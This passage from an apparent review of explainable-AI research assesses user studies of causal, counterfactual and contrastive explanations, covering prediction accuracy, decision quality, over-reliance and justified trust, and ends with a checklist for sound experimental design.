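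Celar and Byrne also tested the effect of familiarity. They kept the cases and the logic of the alcohol app but relabelled everything as chemical safety, so that units of alcohol became pH and a full or empty stomach became one of two technical ratings. People predicted 66 percent of the alcohol app's decisions and 56 percent of the chemical app's. Prior knowledge raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while the wording of the explanation made no detectable difference. Because every group received explanations, the experiment can't show how much of the 66 percent was due to the explanations and how much to what people already knew about drinking.

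### Predicting agents that learn

The alcohol app makes one decision per person, whereas a game-playing agent makes many that depend on each other. Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people who watched video clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. The participants were split into four equal groups. One group saw only the clips. Another also read which variable an action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, one short and one detailed. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

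People given the short causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, significantly higher than the 8.53 for people given no explanation and the 8.97 for those given explanations that named a variable. People given the detailed version averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than no explanation, so the additional detail did not appear to help. Someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 8, so people learned little from the clips alone. The advantage of the short explanations remained when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know".

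This is good evidence that the explanations taught people something useful, but weaker evidence that they were faithful, because the equations behind them describe the game and not the agent. A well-trained agent usually makes good moves, so a person who learns what a good move looks like will predict the agent better, however it chooses its moves.

Neither participants' trust in the agent nor their ratings of how well they understood it rose significantly, even though they had become better at predicting it. Designers usually fear the opposite, that people will feel they understand an agent better without being better able to predict it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent to trust it, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

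The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, extended the explanations to include the later action that the current one makes possible. Ninety people each saw three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each. In two of them, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they worked with the agent on a building task and had to choose the action that would help it most, which tested how well they made decisions with the agent.

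| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Causal plus later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

In the building task, causal explanations were barely better than no explanation, but mentioning the agent's later action raised correct choices by 31 points. Someone who has to help an agent needs to know what it is preparing to do. In the other two scenarios, adding the later action brought no significant gain over the causal explanation alone, so a designer who tested only the attack scenario would have missed the main benefit.

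In the attack scenario, the result also depended on the unit of analysis. Each person made four predictions per scenario. Causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation when the researchers treated all the answers as independent (p = 0.019), but the difference was not quite significant when they compared people's scores (p = 0.056). The second test is safer because four answers from the same person are not independent.

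### Predicting moves without telling agents apart

*RACCER* (2023), an early paper on the search method Gajcin later developed in her thesis, compares its counterfactual explanations with a rival method's. The analysis covers 121 people, who studied an agent in a simple grid game. For each of 10 situations, they saw the agent's action and two similar situations in which it would have acted differently. They then predicted, without explanations, its action in 10 new situations, and repeated the exercise for a second agent.

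People who had seen RACCER's explanations correctly predicted 76.19 percent of the actions, compared with 70.94 percent for the rival method, a significant difference. They also found the explanations more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more trustworthy.

One agent walked around walls to keep costs low, while the other chopped through them to save time. When participants had to choose an agent for a job where only cost or only speed mattered, they picked the right one 53 percent of the time with RACCER's explanations and 59 percent with the rival method's. The difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50 percent. Participants had learned to predict three-quarters of the moves without learning which agent put cost first and which put speed first. People can score well on a prediction task without knowing this, because agents with different priorities act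 the same way in most game situations.

The study had no group without explanations, so the 5-point advantage is only over another explanation method. Both methods could have been better or worse than no explanation.

*ACTER* (2024) describes a study of whether explanations help people find faults. Participants watched a simulated car crash on a highway and read explanations in which the car's earlier actions were different. These explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failure. Their length is one likely reason, since participants had to follow a chain of several situations and actions rather than compare two pictures.

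Gajcin also tested semifactual explanations, which describe a change that would not have altered the agent's decision. The delivery robot might say, "Even with the battery at 18 percent, I would have gone to the charger." People rated these explanations highly, but Gajcin found no significant effect on their understanding of the agent.

### When the explanation is visible during the test

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, reported a far larger effect. They asked 118 people to predict whether an AI would classify chest X-rays as showing pneumonia. One group saw counterfactual images, versions of each X-ray altered until the AI changed its verdict. The other two groups saw the original X-ray with the areas that mattered most to the verdict highlighted by one of two standard methods, LIME or LRP.

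People shown counterfactual images predicted the AI's decisions much better than people shown LRP or LIME explanations. The group averages differed by 1.47 standard deviations for LRP and 1.55 for LIME, where 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect.

Much of this effect may come from the design of the test. Participants could see the explanation while they made their prediction, and a counterfactual image always shows the opposite verdict. If the altered lungs looked clearer than the original, even a participant who knew nothing about how the AI classifies X-rays could infer that it had diagnosed pneumonia. Highlighting doesn't reveal the verdict in this way, because it marks important areas whatever the AI decided.

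A second measure is harder to dismiss. After the task, participants described in their own words what the AI paid attention to, and two people scored whether each answer mentioned cloudiness in the lungs. The counterfactual group again did better, but the effect sizes were smaller, at 0.85 and 0.66. This group had learned something about the AI, though perhaps less than the prediction scores suggest.

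The counterfactual group trusted the AI more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group. Their confidence rose only for correct predictions, which is a good sign. In Hong and Roth's experiment on GPT-4, by contrast, explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

In a pilot study, Mertes and colleagues found that people tended to assume the AI reasoned as they did. In the main study, they therefore had each participant give their own diagnosis before predicting the AI's verdict, a precaution other researchers could copy.

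### Deciding with the system's advice

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) separated understanding from decision-making by running two experiments, each with 45 people in three groups. An imaginary program advised a diabetes patient to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Some participants saw the rule behind the advice, such as a lower dose for more than 17 minutes of planned exercise. Others saw an example of a similar past situation, and a control group saw only the advice.

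In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations and then faced 30 new ones without advice or explanations. For each, they predicted the advice and named the factor that would decide it. People who had seen rules were clearly better at naming the factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice. To predict the program's advice for someone who plans 15 minutes of exercise, a participant has to remember the threshold as well as know that exercise matters.

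The people who had seen rules rated their own understanding of the program higher than the control group did, so a researcher who measured only felt understanding would have reported that the rules were a success. Across all participants, however, felt understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007).

In the second experiment, the program gave incorrect advice in a third of cases because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it advised a lower dose only for more than 20 minutes of exercise, when the correct threshold was 17. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether it had been right, so they could discover where the program failed. They then made 30 decisions while seeing the program's advice.

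Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. Following every piece of advice would have produced 66.7 percent correct answers, so following it more often helped only if people were selective about which advice they followed. Participants knew that the program made mistakes, but they somewhat overestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 75 percent on average.

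With 15 people in each group, these experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Van der Waa and colleagues saw small improvements in decisions and drew no conclusion from them. The increase in following the advice is better supported because it was statistically significant even in such a small study.

Professionals may not benefit more from explanations than other people do. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with an AI's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation of the estimate. The estimate accounted for 7.8 days of the 9.2-day reduction, and the further reduction with explanations was not significant. A hospital that compared only the first and last conditions would have credited the explanations with an improvement that came mostly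 from the estimates. The effect of explanations also varied widely among the sonographers, and some did worse with explanations than without them.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, reached a similar result. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this result. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI systems than today's.

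Explanations may help less as AI systems become more accurate. If an AI is right 98 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, the person does best by accepting nearly all of the AI's answers, and an explanation can improve the result only in the few cases where it exposes an error the person can recognize. Explanations have the most potential to help in tasks where the person knows something the AI doesn't, such as when a sonographer can see that the fetus moved during the scan.

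### Deciding after the system has gone

In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne again showed people decisions and explanations from either the alcohol app or the chemical app. The 173 participants then imagined that each new case described themselves and said whether they would drive, or handle the chemical, instead of predicting the app's decision. They saw no advice for these cases. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the one the app would have made, and the app was always correct.

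Counterfactual explanations led to more accurate decisions than causal ones overall, but the effect was small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation between people. Counterfactual explanations had a clear advantage in eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did in six.

The cases divided according to whether the outcome was good or bad. When the app's decision was good news, people did better with counterfactuals. When it was bad news, they did better with causal explanations:

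| App's decision | Better explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under the limit | Counterfactual | He would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach |
| Over the limit | Causal | He was over the limit because he drank on an empty stomach |

Both of the better explanations mention being over the limit. Celar and Byrne suggest that these explanations help because they name the danger, whether it happened or only could have. If so, the choice between causal and counterfactual wording matters less than whether the explanation names the outcome to avoid. They found this pattern while checking whether the main result held across cases, so a new experiment needs to test it directly. For the delivery robot, a designer could compare "I would have run flat if I had set off" with "I have enough charge because I went to the charger."

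Buçinca and colleagues measured learning more directly, in a study where 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters. Participants completed five tasks alone, then a series of tasks with or without an AI, then five more alone. They chose from seven exercises, and in earlier trials people without help had picked the best one about 30 percent of the time. The AI was right 71.4 percent of the time.

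One of the five groups had no AI. Another received ordinary explanations, which listed everything in favour of the AI's choice. The other three received contrastive explanations, each with a different foil: the choice predicted for a typical layperson, a random exercise, or the participant's own first choice.

Explanations with the predicted foil improved people's unaided decisions significantly more than ordinary explanations did. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI's help, so testing them only then would not have shown this difference.

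This experiment provides some of the best evidence for contrastive explanations because it was large and measured skill before and after. The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was only marginally significant, so part of the improvement may come from seeing any second option. People learned about as much when they were asked for their own first choice as when it was predicted.

The design suited the method when the AI was right, because the foil was the wrong answer that laypeople were most likely to give and the explanation corrected a common mistake. When the AI was wrong, it recommended that mistake and compared it with another wrong answer. Participants still learned more overall, but if the AI had been less accurate, more of its explanations would have supported misconceptions. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only within one session and say that the long-term effect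 is unknown.

### When the AI is wrong

Celar and Byrne tested the extreme case in their last two experiments by reversing every decision the apps made, along with the explanations. For example, the alcohol app might say that someone was under the limit because they had drunk on an empty stomach. In one experiment, 184 people predicted the app's decisions, and in the other, 186 people made their own decisions.

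| Task | Agreement with the alcohol app | Agreement with the chemical app |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | 42% | 52% |
| Decide for oneself | 43% | 53% |

People predicted only 42 percent of the alcohol app's decisions, although it was consistently wrong and they had just seen 16 examples. They had failed to learn how it behaved, apparently because they assumed its decisions were meant to be correct and answered from their own knowledge. When people made their own decisions, they agreed with the app only 43 percent of the time. This low agreement was a good result, because they were correct in the other 57 percent of cases. They were still less accurate than people who had learned from a correct alcohol app, who were right 63 percent of the time.

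People had no prior knowledge to help them with the chemical app. They rated its reversed explanations as more helpful than the alcohol app's, since "safe because of its rating" doesn't sound wrong to someone who has never heard of the rating. An explanation can therefore make an error look reasonable to people who don't know the subject, even though it exposes the same error to people who do. Counterfactual and causal explanations did not differ significantly in helpfulness or accuracy in either experiment.

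### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears when each task is considered separately. In van der Waa's study, rules helped participants name the deciding factor but not predict the advice. In Celar and Byrne's, counterfactuals helped participants make their own decisions but not predict the app's. The claim that explanations improve understanding is too vague for such results to confirm or refute, because each task uses a different part of the explanation.

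Familiarity with the subject can increase or reduce the measured benefit of an explanation. People who know the subject can make better use of an explanation and notice when it is wrong, but they also need it less. In van der Waa's control group, which received no explanations, nearly 70 percent of the factors participants named were correct, compared with 33 percent for guessing, which left less room for improvement. A complicated game leaves more room, which may be one reason the StarCraft studies found larger gains.

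The comparison group may matter most. Explanations can look effective next to a poor alternative, and the X-ray and RACCER studies compared explanations only with other explanations. A control group can also differ from the explanation group in more than one way. In the prediction task in *CausalXRL* (2026), participants chose among eight possible plans for an agent in a strategy game. The control group could look back at earlier states of the game, while the other group had causal models but could not look back. Any difference between the groups would show how causal models compare with access to earlier states, not how they compare with having no aid.

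Whether agreeing with an AI more often improves people's decisions depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is very accurate, anything that persuades people to follow it will improve their decisions, even an explanation that contains no information. If the AI is wrong a third of the time, the same persuasion does little good or causes harm. Two experiments could therefore find opposite effects on decisions even though the explanations changed people's behavior in the same way.

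Finally, many studies are too small to tell a modest effect from none. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where *n* is the number of people needed in each group and *d* is the expected difference divided by the standard deviation. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the counterfactual group was 2.2 points ahead of the causal group, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so *d* is about 0.26. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 240 people per group, and the experiment had just over 40. Its result therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good for prediction. Celar and Byrne's first experiment, with almost 90 people for each kind, makes a large difference unlikely but could also have missed a small one.

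### Checklist for a sound study

van der Waa and colleagues recommend defining what an explanation is for before choosing how to measure it, and combining people's ratings with their behavior. The other items follow from the strengths and weaknesses of the experiments above.

1. Decide which ability the explanation should improve: predicting the system, deciding with it, or deciding without it. Test that ability, and don't infer it from another.
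2. Include a group that sees the system's outputs but no explanations. If the system gives advice, add a group with no system at all, so that the benefit of the advice doesn't count as a benefit of the explanation.
3. Give the groups the same information apart from the feature under test. If one explanation contains an extra number, the other should contain it too.
4. Use new cases, and hide the explanations during a prediction task. If they have to stay visible, check whether someone who knows nothing about the system could read the answer off them.
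5. Include cases in which the system is wrong, and report them separately. Count correct decisions as well as agreement with the system.
6. Include cases that distinguish a correct understanding from a plausible mistake, such as situations in which two agents with different priorities would act differently.
7. Ask people what they expected before they see a why-not explanation. An explanation with the wrong foil tests the choice of foil as much as the explanation.
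8. Ask for people's own judgement separately from their prediction of the system's.
9. Report the scores for guessing and for always following the system, so that readers can see what 60 percent is worth.
10. Calculate the number of participants from the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Compare people's scores, and don't treat each answer as a separate participant.
11. Recruit people who resemble the intended users in their knowledge of the subject, and report whether anyone did worse with explanations.
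12. If the aim is lasting skill, test people before they use the system, immediately afterwards, and again some weeks later.

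## Measuring whether explanations produce justified trust

Some explanations make people trust a system more. Lim and colleagues found this for "why" answers, and Warren and colleagues found that counterfactual answers increased trust more than causal ones did. Whether this is an improvement depends on how reliable the system is. If the pharmacy's dispatch program is wrong about a third of its parcels, a dispatcher who comes to trust it completely will send those parcels the wrong way.

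### Trust, reliance and justified trust

Stated trust is what people report, usually by rating sentences such as "I trust the autonomous system". Reliance is whether they follow the system. A busy dispatcher may distrust the system and follow it anyway, or report trusting it in a questionnaire and still check every parcel. Trust is justified when it matches how reliable the system is in each situation, so a researcher has to know when the system was right to measure it.

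Suppose the program gives the dispatcher 100 recommendations with explanations, and 80 of them are right.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong advice | 16 | 4 | 20 |

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{16}{20} = 80\% \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{8}{80} = 10\%$$

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the dispatcher accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that she rejects. Neither rate is enough alone, since a dispatcher who rejects all advice has no over-reliance.

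Suppose that without explanations she accepted 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Her over-reliance was 40 percent and her under-reliance 25 percent. With only two ways to send a parcel, rejecting wrong advice gives the right decision, so the explanations raised her correct decisions from 72 to 76. They also doubled her over-reliance. She gained only because the program is usually right. If it were right half the time, the same change in her acceptance rates would cut her correct decisions from about 68 to 55.

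With explanations, she became more trusting and worse at telling good advice from bad. Without them, she accepted 75 percent of the right advice and 40 percent of the wrong, a gap of 35 points. With them, she accepted 90 percent of the right advice and 80 percent of the wrong, a gap of 10 points.

These counts treat every accepted recommendation as reliance, although the dispatcher might have made some of the same choices alone. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) deals with this by having people choose before they see the AI's suggestion and counting how often they switch when it differs. Among people who read text explanations, those with no experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3 percent of the time, and those with experience did so 36.9 percent of the time. Experienced people who saw bar charts switched to a wrong suggestion more often, 59.0 percent of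 the time. Experienced people who read text switched to a correct suggestion 51.1 percent of the time.

Even switching misses one kind of over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance to include handing a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate, which can be a mistake even if the AI is right.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff tested the kind of answers his algorithm extracts from an agent's goals, beliefs and preferences. He recruited people online and assigned each to a group that received full, contrastive or no explanations. Everyone read about a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps search-and-rescue teams, with three scenarios for each. After every scenario, they rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. After the third, they also completed a longer trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

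Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, about 35 in each group. These are the median scores on the longer questionnaire:

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 (or 3.17) | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 (or 3.0) | 3.5 |

The paper gives the medians for full explanations twice, with the robot and drone values swapped. The passage comparing full with contrastive explanations gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, while a later passage gives 3.17 for the robot and 3.0 for the drone. One of these must be wrong, but either way contrastive explanations rank first and full explanations last for both systems.

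Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for the robot (p = 0.009) and for the drone (p = 0.042). The drone result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing two systems, which lowers the threshold to 0.025.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, but Winikoff could have missed a moderate benefit. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, groups of 35 can reliably reveal only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

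In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly less likely to believe the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may lower confidence. Contrastive explanations did not have this effect, and in the first two pancake scenarios they led to stronger belief in the system's correctness than full explanations did.

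Self-rated understanding was higher with contrastive than with full explanations in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041). Even if the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The groups also didn't differ in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

### Which explanation people preferred

At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario side by side and chose between them. The preferences were mixed:

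| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
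| Drone gave supplies to a responder | It was there with the supplies, which were still undelivered | No clear preference |
| Drone flew to the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | Opinions divided |

In the third scenario, the foil was tossing the pancake. Few people would expect a robot to do that, and Winikoff thinks this is probably why they preferred the full answer, which included the fact that the first side was ready.

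The fourth scenario seems to have the same problem. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, so a reader would ask why it went to charge instead. The contrastive answer used charging the battery as the foil and explained only that the drone had to reach the station first. Only the full answer mentioned the low battery, which is what the reader needed to know. This is the delivery robot's problem with the waiting customer. The preference for the full answer was stronger here than in any other scenario.

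Some of the full explanations had faults besides their length. In the fifth and sixth scenarios, the drone's job was to deliver supplies, but the full explanation described its task as guiding the responder. Anyone who noticed had a good reason to trust the drone less. Contrastive answers about the drone may therefore have done better partly because they left out this mistake.

### Who was left out of the analysis

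Of the 57 people Winikoff excluded, 12 had failed both attention checks and 18 had failed one, which are routine reasons for exclusion. The other 27 had given inconsistent answers about trust. Winikoff converted scores from the short trust question and the longer questionnaire to a common scale out of 10, and excluded anyone whose two scores differed by 2 or more for either system.

This rule excludes people based on their trust ratings, which are also what the experiment measures. It would exclude someone who answered 6 out of 7 to the short question but averaged 3 out of 5 on the questionnaire, although a person can trust a pancake robot in general and still doubt that it is reliable in every respect. If one kind of explanation left people with more mixed opinions, the rule would remove more people from that group. The exclusions could have made the difference between contrastive and full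 explanations look larger or smaller than it was. Rerunning the tests with those 27 people included would show whether the result depends on excluding them.

Some of the participants' trust also predated the study. Those who trusted technology in general gave higher ratings to both the robot (a correlation of 0.52) and the drone (0.38). Random assignment should spread such people evenly across the groups, but with only 35 in each, some imbalance is likely.

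Winikoff describes both systems as trustworthy, so higher trust in them was more accurate, but a person who trusted everything would also have scored well. Testing whether contrastive answers make trust more accurate would have required scenarios in which the drone made a bad choice and gave its real reasons.

### Evidence from driving, health advice and loans

*Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) compared types of explanation for the behaviour of self-driving cars in a study with 101 participants. According to Winikoff, people given contrastive explanations understood the car no better than those given plain "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. The type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions.

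Those two findings are consistent if blame depends on what the car could have done instead, which a contrastive answer covers. Assigning blame correctly is also part of justified trust. A passenger should trust the car less after a crash it caused, but about as much as before if another driver caused the crash.

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, measured behaviour over a long period rather than collecting ratings in a session of a few minutes. Forty-eight children with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 14, used an app at home for up to three months. Whenever they logged in, a cartoon robot showed four activities and recommended the first. For each child, the robot rotated between stating its goal ("I want you to learn…"), putting the same goal in emotional terms ("It would make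 me happy if you learn…"), and giving no explanation.

The comparison included just 15 children, who followed 23 percent of the recommendations that came without an explanation and only 9 percent of those that came with one (p = 0.011). Neither type of explanation alone differed significantly from no explanation once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for a harmful effect is suggestive at best.

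*Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) offers three possible reasons. The children may not have read the longer text and picked activities more or less at random. They may have read it and decided they already knew what the activity would teach. Or the explanation may have made them stubborn. Random picking alone doesn't fit the numbers well, because children choosing at random from four activities would pick the recommended one 25 percent of the time, far more than 9 percent. It could still be part of the reason if many children closed the list without choosing.

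If the second reason is correct, the explanations helped children choose well, since a child who already knows how to recognise low blood sugar is right to skip a quiz about it. The app recorded which activity a child picked but not whether the recommendation suited the child, so these figures measure reliance without showing whether it was justified. The robot's stated reason was also a weak guide, because the program chose it at random from all the learning goals the activity served.

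In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), participants in a simulated loan office worked with one AI that was right about 90 percent of the time and another that was right about 65 percent. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important factors, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation, and 4.22 when participants could question the AI and try out changes to an application.

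These figures rise steadily, but they come from 15 people spread over four conditions, fewer than four per condition on average. Sunny describes the sample as large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but by the rule of thumb used earlier, that would take about 64 people per group. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each person judged 5 or 15 applications with each AI, and it describes the trust scale both as having five points and as running from 1 to 7.

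Worryingly, people in the study accepted the less accurate AI more readily when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. Sunny attributes this to fairness, since people often treated decisions they could understand as fair. Fair treatment may be a good reason to accept a decision, but it isn't evidence that the decision is correct. The loan game measured trust only through self-reports, so we can't tell from it whether people approved more bad loans as a result.

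### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many studies ask people how well they understand a system after reading an explanation. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed why the answers are unreliable. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they first taught people to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then asked them to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.

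After rating how well they understood various devices, participants wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Their ratings then dropped, and dropped again after a test question, such as how to pick a cylinder lock. After reading an expert's explanation, they judged that their original understanding had been shallow. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It is greater for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta. For example, people can use a zipper every day without noticing that they don't know how it works, though they can usually tell when they don't know a country's capital.

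A user who has just read a fluent explanation of an agent can overestimate how well they understand it, as people do with a zipper before they try to explain how it works. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues found this illusion in people who used explanations of a system that predicts loan defaults. A rise in self-rated understanding may therefore mean that the explanation taught people something, or only that it strengthened the illusion. Winikoff's only significant result on understanding was a self-rating, so it can't distinguish between the two.

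Having people write their own explanation before they rate their understanding makes the ratings more modest, but not necessarily a better measure of what they know about a particular agent. In three preregistered studies, Meyers et al. (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, 2023) found that people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings for unrelated things. For example, after struggling to explain a zipper, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. The drop may therefore be partly a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a specific gap.

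The mere existence of an explanation can affect people's ratings. In the four experiments of *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, people said they understood a new natural phenomenon better when they were told that scientists understood it, although nobody explained it to them. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. A "Why?" button might similarly make users feel that they understand, even if they never press it. Children in the diabetes app could press a question mark to get an explanation for quiz questions and tips, but few did so often.

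A prediction task avoids these problems because its answers are right or wrong. It also gives participants some evidence of how well they can predict the agent, especially if they learn their scores.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether explanations help people reject an AI's mistakes. In the clearest of them, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*). Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions still became more accurate overall, which can happen when an AI is usually right.

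Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate assessments of the car's photographs and of its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the overall advice more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more likely to be right in those cases. When the two disagreed, people made the same decisions as they did without seeing the separate assessments.

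An explanation can increase people's reliance on an AI even when the developer doesn't intend to persuade anyone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when they also saw a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. More persuasive wording brought no further increase, and the most extreme version seems to have been less convincing.

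Explanations don't reliably correct under-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people knew that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, but after seeing its answer, they were correct only 49.8 percent of the time. They would probably have done better by following it every time. An explanation left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8 percent, but made them significantly more confident.

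None of these experiments tested contrastive or counterfactual answers specifically, and direct evidence on them is scarce. *Show Me How* (2025), a study of counterfactual explanations for people with no technical background, leaves open whether such explanations foster over-reliance. Novice users seemed inclined to accept what a chatbot told them about the counterfactuals, while better-informed users were more cautious, but the researchers did not measure over-reliance directly. The closest test is Celar and Byrne's earlier experiment with apps that were always wrong, in which counterfactual and causal explanations did equally well.

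Either result is plausible. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim than on whether they receive an explanation. Suppose the dispatch program recommends the courier rather than the robot because the parcel weighs 12 kilograms, but the dispatcher is holding the parcel and can tell that it weighs about 2. The contrastive answer shows her the one factor that decided the recommendation, so she can reject the advice at once. She might have missed that factor in a full explanation that listed ten.

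The same form of answer could do harm if the program's mistake is something the dispatcher can't check, such as an outdated estimate of the robot's range. The answer presents only what favours the recommendation over the foil, so she would hear a short, specific case against the option she should have chosen.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes a different remedy, which is to give people reasons why the AI might be wrong when their trust is high. It cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary supporting explanations. They could also make people reject good advice, so a test has to measure under-reliance too. For the dispatcher, a counter-explanation might be that the robot would be cheaper and that nobody has updated its range since the battery was replaced.

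### When an explanation should lower trust

People often ignore systems that perform better than they do, and would make better decisions if they followed them. This is one argument for persuasive explanations, but such explanations would also persuade people when the program is wrong, and would keep persuading them after an update, when the program may be worse. Telling users the program's track record would give them a reason to follow it that changes with its accuracy.

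A good explanation of a bad decision should make people trust the system less. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested this with pairs of AI-written answers to the same question. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents, while the other either covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the language model's memory, with no source. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again after seeing truthful explanations, such as a list of supporting passages for the good answer and a statement that the other had no traceable origin.

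People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with them. In 69 cases they switched from preferring the worse answer to preferring the better one. Their lower trust in the weaker answer was justified by what they had learned about it. But in Winikoff's experiment, full explanations lowered people's belief that a system had acted correctly, even though it had. A questionnaire that recorded only the fall in trust would not distinguish these two results.

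Even after the improvement, people didn't favour the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some considered sources irrelevant to questions of taste. The evidence also comes from only 21 participants, six of whom completed every set of questions and so supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

Łajewska and Balog's explanations could tell people directly which answers were weak because the researchers had made those answers weak themselves. A deployed system would first have to detect that its answer had no good source. If it attached a convincing list of passages that didn't support the answer, the explanation would raise trust where people should be most careful.
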